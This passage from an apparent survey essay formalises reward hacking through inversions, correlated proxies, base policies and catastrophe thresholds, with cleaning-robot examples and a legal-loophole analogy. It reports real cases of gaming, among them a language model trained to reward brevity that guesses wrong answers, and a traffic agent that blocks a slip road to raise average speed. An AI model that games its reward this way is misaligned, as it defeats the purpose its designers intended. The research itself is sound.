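Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is an arrow. A policy's return under a reward depends on how far the policy's point lies in the direction of the reward's arrow.

If a robot has only an attic and a kitchen to clean, its policies can be plotted in two dimensions. The horizontal position of a policy is its probability of cleaning the attic, and the vertical position is its probability of cleaning the kitchen. The randomized policies fill a square, with the four deterministic ones at its corners. Under the reward [1, 1], policies with equal returns lie on parallel lines that slope down at 45 degrees. Under [1, 0.9], the lines are slightly steeper.

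The policy in the middle of the square cleans each room half the time. One line of each kind passes through it, and the two lines divide the area around it into four wedges. Compared with the middle, both returns are higher in one wide wedge and lower in the other, while in each narrow wedge one return is higher and the other lower. For example, if the robot raises its probability of cleaning the attic to 0.6 and lowers its probability of cleaning the kitchen to 0.395, its return under [1, 1] falls from 1 to 0.995, while its return under [1, 0.9] rises from 0.95 to 0.9555.

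The narrow wedges reach the point where the lines cross, so any disc around that point, however small, contains part of them and therefore an inversion. The wedges disappear only if the two lines coincide. The arrows then point either in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite directions, which inverts every pair of policies that the rewards don't tie.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai, Skalse and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry for larger environments. The visit counts of all policies form a convex solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. The paper measures the difference between two rewards by the angle between their arrows, after removing any part of an arrow that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. This angle is zero exactly when the rewards are equivalent. In the robot's square, the arrows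 are about 3 degrees apart, so a small step in a random direction from the middle has about a 1 in 60 chance of landing in a narrow wedge. The pair is still hackable, as it would be at 90 degrees.

### From the picture to a proof

The proof is short if the agent can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both, namely one with the highest return under the second reward among those that are best under the first. Any policy with a higher return under the second would have a lower return under the first, and unhackability rules out such an inversion. By the same argument, some policy is worst under both.

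We can rescale the returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1 under each reward. If some policy scores 0.3 under the first reward and 0.7 under the second, compare it with an agent that tosses a coin between the best and worst policies, which scores 0.5 under both. The coin-tossing agent ranks above that policy under the first reward and below it under the second, so there is an inversion after all. Every policy must therefore have the same rescaled score under both rewards, which makes the rewards equivalent.

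This argument doesn't cover policies without memory, which choose afresh each time they reach a state. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once and remembers the result walks steadily to one end, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues deal with this by proving that within an open set of policies, small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every possible direction. The visit counts therefore fill a small disc, or a ball in higher dimensions, where the wedge argument works. Because return is linear in the visit counts, the agreement between the rewards inside this disc extends to the whole set.

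The result fails without linearity. The Alignment Forum summary illustrates this with two functions of a single number. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, while tanh rises everywhere. The two functions never rank a pair of numbers in opposite orders, but ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value and tanh gives them different ones. Returns cannot behave this way because they are linear in visit counts, and a linear function that is flat along a direction in one region is flat along that direction everywhere.

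### Finite sets of policies

With finitely many policies, there are gaps between the points, so two rewards can order points in the gaps differently without reversing the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that for any reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. The theorem applies to the set of all deterministic policies when the environment has finitely many states and actions, because that set is then finite.

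The proof gradually rotates the original reward vector until it points in the opposite direction. At first the ranking of policies doesn't change. Two policies must have equal value before their order can reverse, so the required reward is the first one that ties some policies the original reward ranked differently, when no pair has yet been reversed.

In the cleaning robot example, the reward function [1, 1.5, 3] ranks cleaning only the kitchen, which returns 3, just above cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, which returns 2.5. The kitchen's reward can gradually fall from 3 without changing the ranking until it reaches 2.5, where the two policies tie. So [1, 1.5, 2.5] is unhackable with the original reward, but any lower value for the kitchen reverses the order of the two policies.

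*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose there are three policies, one that always cleans the attic, one that never does, and one that tosses a coin to decide. The third policy's return is always halfway between the other two, so if any two tie, all three do, and the reward is trivial. The proof assumed that the arrow could be turned round without passing through a trivial reward, which is impossible here. When the visit counts all lie on one line, two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or exactly opposed.

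The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight that is easy to exclude and doesn't change the broader conclusions. That seems right for the set of all deterministic policies. But two points always lie on a line, so the correction applies to the two-policy set in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. If two rewards are unhackable on that set, either they rank the two policies the same way or at least one reward values both policies equally.

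According to the summary on the Alignment Forum, Theorem 2 is also unlikely to be of much help in practice, because the new reward can be a small perturbation of the old one, almost the same on the policies in question. With two actions and 20 states, there are already more than a million deterministic policies, and with so many points, the arrow may have to stop after a very small turn. A designer who can specify a proxy that close to the true reward has already done nearly all the work of specifying the true reward.

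### When a reward can be simplified

The reward in Theorem 2 doesn't have to preserve ties, whereas a simplification does. Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists. First, group together the policies that have equal returns under the original reward. The visit counts of two policies in the same group differ in some direction, and any simplification must treat movement in that direction as making no difference. Let k be the number of independent directions of this kind across all the groups, and let d be the number of independent directions in which visit counts differ across the whole set. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

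$$k \le d - 2$$

The arrow of a simplification must be at right angles to all k directions. If that leaves only one dimension, the arrow can be lengthened, shortened or reversed, but turning it requires at least two dimensions.

(The paper defines dimension by counting linearly independent visit-count vectors, which gives one more than d. Its proof needs the lower number. The same slip affects a corollary, which promises a non-trivial simplification for any finite set of at least two policies with different returns. If there are exactly two, tying them makes the reward trivial.)

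For the cleaning robot, with points awarded room by room, d is 3. The reward [1, 1.5, 2] has no ties, so k is 0 and a simplification exists. The reward [1, 1, 1] ties the three single rooms, so k is 2. It has no simplification, because any reward that preserves those ties has to give every room the same number of points. A true reward with many ties seems harder to simplify than one with few.

Skalse and colleagues also analyzed an environment with two states in which the agent chooses which state to go to next. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked in 24 strict orders, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these. In one of the 12, a simplification can tie the two lowest policies but not the two in the middle. Here d is 2, so no further non-trivial simplification is possible after one tie. They confirmed with software that any reward function that ties three of the policies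 also ties the fourth.

On an infinite policy set that contains no open set, a proxy may be hackable or unhackable. Suppose policies A, B and C return 2, 1 and 0 under the true reward, and 2, 0 and 0 under a proxy. If the agent can also choose randomly between B and C, with any probabilities, the proxy is still a simplification, because every such mixture returns less than A under both rewards. If the agent can also mix A with C, the proxy becomes hackable. Choosing A a quarter of the time and C otherwise returns 0.5 under both rewards, while B returns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy.

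### Inversions from a wrong model of the world

An agent can also go wrong with a good reward if it plans with a bad *world model*, a model of how the environment responds to its actions. Suppose a delivery robot's reward correctly favours prompt delivery, but its map shows a closed bridge as open. The route over the bridge looks best on the map but is actually the slowest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two world models as *exploitable* if, under the same reward, some policy is strictly better than another in one model and strictly worse in the other.

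The paper treats this and reward hacking as two cases of a *value inversion*. Two ways of valuing policies, $J_1$ and $J_2$, admit a value inversion on Π if it contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$$

The two valuations may differ in their rewards or in their models of the environment. The main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial valuations that are not equivalent have an inversion on that set of policies. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

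The earlier proof doesn't apply here because return is linear in rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. The new proof uses the slope of each return, meaning how the return changes when the agent slightly alters its action probabilities. If some small change raises one return and lowers the other, then making that change and making its opposite give two policies that form an inversion. Otherwise the two slopes point in the same direction throughout the open set. Because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement on a small open set implies that the two returns rank policies the same way everywhere.

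The two cases differ for finite sets. The paper constructs a task with two states in which one policy earns the full reward at every step, another never earns anything, and a third earns it in only one of the states. The third policy ranks between the other two under every world model, so all world models are equivalent on these three policies. The task therefore has no counterpart to the safe, non-equivalent proxy of Theorem 2, even though the visit counts don't lie on one line.

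Every exploitable pair of world models gives rise to a hackable pair of reward functions, but the converse is false. Suppose one function rewards pressing a left-hand button, another rewards pressing a right-hand button, and the two policies are to always press left and to always press right. The two functions rank the policies in opposite orders, but no error about where the agent ends up could reverse their ranking, because the returns don't depend on the agent's location.

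The paper also proposes a weaker condition, which ignores an inversion unless both differences in return exceed some tolerance ε. This gives a positive result for world models. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which two models can differ in the probability they assign to any event at the next step. No inversion larger than ε is possible if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

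$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For example, with δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. The formula is exact in the sense that for any longer horizon, some pair of models with that δ has a larger inversion.

### Possible and actual hacking

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it counts harmless inversions. An agent trained to wash dishes might do far more good by solving climate change, which would score badly on the dishwashing reward. That is an inversion, but training for clean dishes is very unlikely to lead to that behaviour. A simple behaviour with low proxy return and high true return is more worrying. It might appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy, and the true return might then fall as training continued.

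One suggestion is to count only inversions in which the true returns differ by more than some amount. Another is to weight inversions by how likely training is to encounter them. Either change would need information that the basic definition leaves out, such as how large the returns are or how the training algorithm searches.

Hackability also does not guarantee hacking. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often training on a proxy harms the true reward in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They made proxies by blending a true reward with a second random one in different proportions, then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. By Theorem 1, almost every such proxy forms a hackable pair with the true reward if randomized policies are allowed, so most of the hackable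 pairs did not produce this pattern. The rate depends on the environments chosen. In an earlier study that Skalse and colleagues cite, hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

These results weaken one conclusion that Skalse and colleagues draw from their theorem, that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable is well supported, since a learned reward is unlikely to rank all policies exactly as people would, but it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimized. A proxy can lack a guarantee of safety and still do no harm in a particular training run. Their advice to check a policy learned from such a reward before deploying it doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

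Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, distinguish whether hacking is possible from whether it occurs by looking at the policies that are optimal under the proxy. They study language models trained on a proxy that combines rewards, such as one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. They define hacking as occurring if every policy that is optimal under the combined reward has a lower true return than some policy that scores lower on the combined reward.

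In the simplified model, a language model can guess the answer or work it out. In one illustration, a guess is always short and is right 10 percent of the time, while a worked answer is short 10 percent of the time and right 91 percent of the time. The last column below uses an invented true reward that gives correctness and brevity almost equal weight, and the last row adds a policy whose answers are sometimes neither right nor short.

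| Policy | Proxy: correctness plus brevity | True reward: correctness only | True reward: 0.52 × correctness + 0.48 × brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.532 |
| Always work it out | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.521 |
| Guess 95% of the time, otherwise fail on both | 1.045 | 0.095 | 0.505 |

If only correctness matters, guessing is best under the proxy but, under the true reward, far worse than working out the answer, so this is hacking by Li and colleagues' definition. If brevity matters almost as much as correctness, the pair is still hackable, because the two rewards rank the last two policies in opposite orders. But guessing is then best under both rewards, so training that reaches the proxy's optimum does no harm.

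Li and colleagues found the harmful version in real training. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the sum of the two rewards and asked it for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. It answered 1 with no working. The correct answer is 4. A larger model trained the same way solved 22 percent of its mathematics problems within four attempts, compared with 58 percent when brevity was rewarded only in correct answers.

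## Definitions of reward hacking that add a baseline

Two reward functions can form a hackable pair even if training on the proxy only improves the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that applies only when training makes the policy worse. They judge this by comparing the trained policy with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving.

### What the definition should exclude

If an engineer trains a system on the negative of the true reward, the true return falls during training. But it would be odd to call this reward hacking, because nobody would have mistaken the negative for a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore want a definition that separates plausible proxies from rewards unrelated to the aim.

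They also want the definition to specify how low the true return must fall. People readily call it reward hacking when training on a learned reward makes a language model produce nonsense, but they may not when its responses are only mediocre.

Some earlier work assumed that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than a fixed amount in any state. Laidlaw and colleagues also reject this assumption, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states.

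### Correlation and a threshold

Designers usually have some range of behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy. Average speed is a reasonable measure of how well traffic is flowing as long as people drive roughly as they normally do. Laidlaw and colleagues express this as a correlation. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, R and $\tilde R$ the true and proxy rewards, and J and $\tilde J$ the corresponding returns. They scale visit counts to add up to 1, so a return here is an average reward per step. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

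$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

The average is over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and σ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards there. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi_0)$$

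The proxy is *hackable* if this holds for some policy that maximizes $\tilde J$.

Suppose a cleaning robot's proxy reward comes from a camera that measures how clean the floor looks, and the fastest way to make the floor look clean is to push dirt under the rug.

| What the robot does | True reward | Proxy reward | Share of the base policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands idle | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Removes dirt | 4 | 3 | 40% |
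| Pushes dirt under the rug | 1 | 4 | 10% |

The base policy has a true return of 1.7 and a proxy return of 1.6. The product of the two rewards averages 5.2, which is 2.48 more than the product of their averages. Dividing 2.48 by the product of the standard deviations, 1.9 and 1.625, gives r = 0.80, so the camera is a correlated proxy. The policy that maximizes the proxy return always pushes dirt under the rug. This raises the proxy return to 4 but lowers the true return to 1, which is reward hacking because the base policy's true return is 1.7.

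A proxy that is hackable in this sense also forms a hackable pair with the true reward in Skalse and colleagues' sense, unless the base policy already maximized the proxy. The optimized policy scores higher than the base policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward, which is an inversion. The converse fails because an inversion between two other policies may not affect the comparison with the base policy. A constant reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but it isn't a proxy under this definition because its standard deviation is zero, which makes the correlation undefined.

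A high correlation does not prevent hacking. If the base policy spent 60 percent of its time idle and 40 percent removing dirt, r would be 1, yet optimizing the proxy would lower the true return from 1.6 to 1. The correlation covers only acts the base policy performs. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as an advantage of their definition, because it lets the two rewards diverge without limit in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

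The definition also covers rewards learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 0.9 if a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance.

However, requiring only that r be positive is a weak test of whether a proxy is reasonable. Unless a reward has zero correlation with the true reward, either it or its negative will pass. The definition excludes the negative of the true reward, as intended, but admits a nearly irrelevant reward with r = 0.01. A minimum value of r would exclude such rewards, but someone would have to choose it.

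### Tests in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in four fairly realistic settings and one toy one:

- **Traffic.** A trained policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true reward is shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed.
- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions in a simulated population. The proxy omits the political cost of certain decisions.
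- **Blood glucose.** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **Human feedback.** A language model trains on a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward.
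- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters tomatoes on a grid. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In every case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing the proxy lowered the true return. The table gives medians over five training runs. The "with penalty" column is for policies that were also penalized for departing from the base policy's behaviour.

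| Setting | Base policy | True return of base policy | After optimizing proxy | With penalty | After training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Imitates a standard model of human driving | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | Imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
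| Human feedback | Language model trained on example responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomatoes | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, a car on the slip road learned to stop permanently. This kept other cars from merging, so highway traffic stayed fast and the average speed rose, but the cars stuck behind the stopped one never arrived.

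These results show that the definition covers well-known examples of reward hacking, but not that it excludes the cases it should. An earlier study had used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations to demonstrate reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings partly to ensure that hacking would occur without a penalty. In the human-feedback case, the "true" reward is a model of human preferences. The researchers did not train on it directly because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

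### Staying close to the base policy

The stationary car does something that human drivers hardly ever do, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy can avoid hacking by not straying too far from the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ be the scaled visit counts of the new policy and the base policy, and measure the distance between them by $\chi^2 = \sum (\mu_\pi - \mu_0)^2 / \mu_0$, summed over states and actions. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

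$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

so a policy whose gain on the proxy outweighs the penalty on the right must also have improved on the true reward. Suppose the cleaning robot works 80 percent of the time instead of 50, with the same mix of removing and hiding dirt. Then χ² is 0.36, and the formula guarantees that the true return rises by at least 0.55. (It actually rises by 1.02.) If the robot always hides dirt, χ² is 9 and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.73, close to the actual loss of 0.70. The guarantee is not always useful, since Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves on both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

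The penalty applies to the states a policy reaches as well as to its individual actions, which matters when small changes accumulate. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can take almost the same actions as the base policy while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep this definition of hacking but change what the agent optimizes. The designer knows the proxy but not the true reward, so they consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Let z be the policy's gain in proxy return, measured in standard deviations. The worst possible change in true return, also in standard deviations, is then

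$$r z - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}$$

For the robot that works 80 percent of the time, this guarantees a gain of 0.78 instead of 0.55. For the robot that always hides dirt, it gives a loss of exactly 0.70, so no reward with the same correlation, average and spread could be worse for that policy than the true reward in the example.

This calculation needs a value for r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues treat r as a setting the designer chooses, with lower values giving more caution. They also point out that the worst case can be arbitrarily bad for acts the base policy never performs, so there is no guarantee about hiding dirt for a robot whose base policy never does it, even with r = 1.

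### Changing the base policy

The base policy determines both whether a reward counts as a proxy and how low the true return must fall for reward hacking to occur. The rows below show how much this choice matters for the cleaning robot. Every row has the same rewards and the same optimized policy, which always pushes dirt under the rug and has a true return of 1.

| Base policy | Idle | Removes dirt | Hides dirt | r | True return | Is always hiding dirt reward hacking? |
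|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.65 | No, the true return rises |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Diligent | 0% | 80% | 20% | −1 | 3.4 | No, the reward is not a proxy |

An owner who had a lazy robot is slightly better off than before, so it seems reasonable not to call this hacking. It is stranger that the definition also excludes the case of the diligent robot, whose owner suffers the largest loss, from 3.4 to 1. The diligent robot never stands idle, so its behaviour varies only between removing dirt and hiding it, and the reward based on the camera is higher for hiding it.

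The camera is arguably a bad measure for a robot that already works all day, but its designer may have chosen it with ordinary, often idle robots in mind. The definition could allow for this by using one policy to test the correlation and another to set the threshold. If the average robot's policy were used for the correlation and the diligent robot's for the threshold, always hiding dirt would count as hacking.

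The simulation results also depend on the baseline. In the traffic setting, one policy trained with a penalty on individual actions had a median true return of −1.29 thousand. This beats the human-driving baseline of −2.28 thousand, so it isn't hacking. If the city had already adopted the policy that scored −1.15 thousand, the same driving would fall below the baseline and count as hacking, provided that average speed still correlated with the true reward under the new base policy. Choosing a baseline is partly a judgement about what people are entitled to expect, much like asking in law what a reasonable person would have done.

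### Comparing with the best policy, or with no policy

A designer can avoid choosing a base policy by comparing a policy's true return with the best possible one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls a proxy *misspecified* if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the optimal policy under the true reward. The camera is misspecified for all three robots, because its optimal policy has a true return of 1, while always removing dirt would return 4. The paper uses a reference policy only to generate behaviour for people to compare with the trained policy's. That reference policy can be poor, whereas the paper associates Laidlaw and colleagues' approach with settings where a good one is available.

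This standard does not depend on what happened before training, but it is very strict. A proxy that leads to a true return of 3.99 is also misspecified, though hardly anyone would say a robot with that return had hacked its reward. The paper uses "reward hacking" only informally, for proxies that fail to produce the desired behaviour when optimized.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does without a comparison policy altogether. On this definition, reward hacking occurs when there is some state and action for which the proxy far exceeds the true reward:

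$$\tilde R(s,a) \gg R(s,a)$$

The camera overestimates the reward for hiding dirt by 3 points. This is presumably the sort of error Singha means, though the definition doesn't specify how large the excess must be. A difference in points is also a poor guide to behaviour. If the proxy were the true reward plus 100 at every step, it would overestimate everything, but the robot would still behave perfectly.

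The definition also misses proxies that undervalue the right act. Suppose a camera gives 0 for idling, 0.5 for removing dirt and 1 for hiding it. The camera's reward never exceeds the true reward, but the robot will still hide dirt all day. This counts as hacking for the average robot under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, since r is 0.62 and the true return falls from 1.7 to 1.

Singha also measures how badly a policy is misaligned by averaging the absolute difference between the two rewards over the states and actions that the policy visits. This measure captures underestimates and ignores errors the policy never encounters, but it would still give the harmless proxy a score of 100. As a remedy, Singha proposes giving a reward less weight when the agent's value estimates or the human annotators disagree. This assumes that large errors come with high uncertainty. The assumption fails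 when several annotators all see a clean floor and don't look under the rug, because they agree with one another but are wrong.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that knowing two rewards are hackable does not tell us whether the resulting policy is good or bad. They also have two objections to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. First, the base policy can be chosen freely, so a policy that does worse than a very good base policy may still be beneficial. Second, a single threshold does not distinguish a policy that does slightly worse from one that does much worse. In the pandemic simulation, one policy trained with a penalty on individual actions scored −12.29, against −12.26 for the base policy. Read literally, the definition puts it in the same category as the policy that scored −29.57.

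Their summary of the definition omits the correlation condition and requires only that a policy score higher than the base policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Under that version, hiding dirt would count as hacking for the owner of the diligent robot.

Marklund and colleagues use two reference points instead. The *baseline value*, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the sequence comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program, independently of the true reward. In the building game Minecraft, filling every cell of the world with a random block is one example of a very simple distribution. It would wipe out the city a player had built, but it would be very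 unlikely to produce the city the player would most hate. For η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

So η measures the share of value lost, out of what people already had or would have gained without the agent. In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, where human activity moves the world towards a state people like, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that brings the value down to 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also brings the value below the baseline, but only slightly.

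Suppose that without the cleaning robot, the owner would do some cleaning herself, for a value of 2, and that a random arrangement of everything in the house would have a value of −8. Always hiding dirt has a value of 1, which is 1 less than without the robot. This loss is a tenth of the difference between 2 and −8, so always hiding dirt is 0.1-catastrophic, which is harmful but far from a disaster.

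The baseline value is less arbitrary than a base policy because it depends on what would actually happen without the agent, but it is still hard to establish. If the owner would have done nothing, the baseline value is 0 and the robot that hides dirt is an improvement. If she would have hired a cleaner who achieved a value of 3.4, the same robot does more than twice as much harm as when she would have cleaned the house herself.

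## Whether one formal definition covers both

To compare a loophole with a hackable reward, we have to describe both in the same terms. Neither Katz and Sandroni nor Skalse and colleagues do this, so the translations and the haulier's numbers below are ours, based on their definitions.

### Scoring acts by text and by purpose

The simplest translation treats the text of a rule as a proxy reward and its purpose as the true reward. An act scores 1 on the proxy if the text permits it and 0 if not. It scores 1 on the true reward if it conforms to the purpose and 0 if not.

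| Act | Text (proxy) | Purpose (true) |
|---|---|---|
| w: 150 kg in one trip, with payment | 1 | 1 |
| x: 150 kg in two light trips | 1 | 0 |
| y: a light load of 80 kg | 1 | 1 |
| z: 150 kg in one trip, without payment | 0 | 0 |

With scores like these, two acts form an inversion only if one scores 1 on the text and 0 on the purpose while the other scores 0 and 1. This requires a permitted act that defeats the purpose and a forbidden act that serves it. The rule "No dogs allowed" meets this condition because it allows the pig and excludes the guide dog. The town's fee doesn't, because it forbids nothing the town would want. The pair is therefore unhackable, even though the fee has a loophole, x.

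This is because ties don't count as inversions. The text gives x and w the same score, so it never ranks x above w. If the haulier were an agent trained on this score, the score would give him no reason to switch from w to x. But hauliers choose among the permitted acts for their own reasons rather than trying to be as legal as possible, and the text leaves them free to choose either act when two are tied.

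Under this translation, hackability can also change while the loophole stays the same. If the town banned light loads on Sundays for no good reason, a Sunday trip with 80 kg would score 0 on the text and 1 on the purpose. The pair would then be hackable, though splitting a heavy load would work as before.

### Half-lawful conduct

Suppose the haulier tosses a coin, takes the light load (y) if it lands heads and evades the fee (z) if it lands tails. His average score is 0.5 on both the text and the purpose. Splitting the load (x) scores 1 on the text and 0 on the purpose. It therefore ranks above the coin toss on the text and below it on the purpose, so the pair has become hackable.

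The same thing happens with almost any rule. Skalse and colleagues' theorem for randomized policies shows that two non-trivial rewards are hackable unless they rank every mixture in the same order. Scores of 0 and 1 can do that only if L and P are identical. So once mixtures count, any mismatch between text and purpose makes the pair hackable, even if there is no loophole. For example, a ban on all animals excludes guide dogs but admits nothing unwelcome. Bringing a guide dog scores 0 on the text and 1 on the purpose. Tossing a coin between coming alone and bringing a pig scores 0.5 on both, so the text and purpose rank these two options in opposite orders. Hackability therefore misses the haulier's loophole without mixtures, and with them it can't distinguish a loophole from a rule that is only too strict.

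"Half lawful" probably has no meaning in court. A judge considers what the haulier did, and once the coin has landed he has either carried a light load or evaded the fee. In Katz and Sandroni's model, too, each option on a menu is either legal or illegal. A lawyer who gives a scheme a 50 percent chance of standing up in court is expressing doubt about whether the scheme is in L.

Averages make more sense for an official reviewing a year's traffic. A haulier who splits every heavy load has a spotless legal record, but the town loses the fee every time. One who alternates between light loads and evasion breaks the law on half his journeys but costs the town half as much. The haulier with the better legal record therefore costs the town more. Courts don't offset unlawful journeys with lawful ones, though, so the average measures compliance but is not a legal verdict.

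### Adding the haulier's profit

The difficulty with both versions is that a law is usually a constraint, whereas a reward is an objective. The fee limits how the haulier may pursue an aim he already has. We have to combine the rule with that aim to get something comparable to a proxy reward.

Suppose a customer pays 17 to have the 150 kg moved, each trip now costs 2, and the light load earns a profit of 2. The haulier's objective is his profit if the text permits the act, and 0 if it doesn't.

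| Act | Profit | Profit if permitted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 17 − 2 − 10 = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| x | 17 − 4 = 13 | 13 | 0 |
| y | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| z | 17 − 2 = 15 | 0 | 0 |

His objective ranks x above w, but the purpose ranks w above x. This inversion between two single acts requires neither a coin nor a forbidden act that serves the purpose. It is also the one that matters in practice, because he will choose x.

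In general, this pair is hackable if some loophole pays more than some act that serves the purpose, but that doesn't mean anyone will use the loophole. If each trip costs 11 and the customer pays 26, the haulier earns 5 from one heavy trip and 4 from two light ones, so he pays the fee. The pair remains hackable if the light load still earns 2, because x then ranks above y on his objective and below it on the purpose, even though this inversion involves an option he had no reason to consider.

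Giving z a score of 0 is also a choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats profit as a corporation's reward and the penalties for breaking the law as a loss of expected profit. On that approach, evasion earns the haulier 15 minus the expected fine. If the town catches one evader in ten and fines him 50, z is worth 10 and x remains the best choice. If the fine is only 10, z is worth 14 and he evades. Both z and x then rank above w on his objective and below it on the purpose. When penalties count only as lost profit, an inversion doesn't distinguish avoidance from evasion, so we need the text of the law to separate them.

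### Manipulable laws and hackable pairs

A law can be manipulable without any hackable pair, and a pair can be hackable without any manipulable law.

Suppose a town wants to protect people from dangerous fumes and orders them to burn whichever available fuel gives off the least visible smoke. Charcoal gives off less smoke than wood, but suppose its carbon monoxide makes it more dangerous indoors. A single ranking, by smoke, generates this law, so by the Manipulation Theorem the law isn't manipulable. But ranking the fuels by safety, the law's purpose, reverses their order, so the pair of rankings is hackable.

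Suppose that the makers of the duress law considered every menu and approved each result. Text and purpose then select the same options on every menu, so L minus P is always empty and no inversion is possible, even with mixtures. The law is still manipulable by contraction, because helping in the robbery becomes legal once the man has put his manuscript out of reach.

A critic may reply that no lawmaker would approve of a man who hides his manuscript so that he can lawfully rob a bank. That is probably true, but it would mean that lawmakers care about how a person's options came about as well as what they are. A law based only on the available options therefore leaves out part of its purpose.

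### Putting the menu into the state

Reinforcement learning can represent this naturally because a reward can depend on the state. Here, the state records which options the man has. At the start, he either leaves the manuscript where it is or puts it out of reach. Then the gangsters arrive, and he chooses from the options that remain. The proxy reward is 1 if his final choice is legal given the options he has at that point. The true reward depends on whether the makers would approve of his conduct, including how he came to have those options.

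| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the manuscript, then give it up | 1 | 1 |
| Hide the manuscript, then help in the robbery | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the manuscript, then help in the robbery | 0 | 0 |

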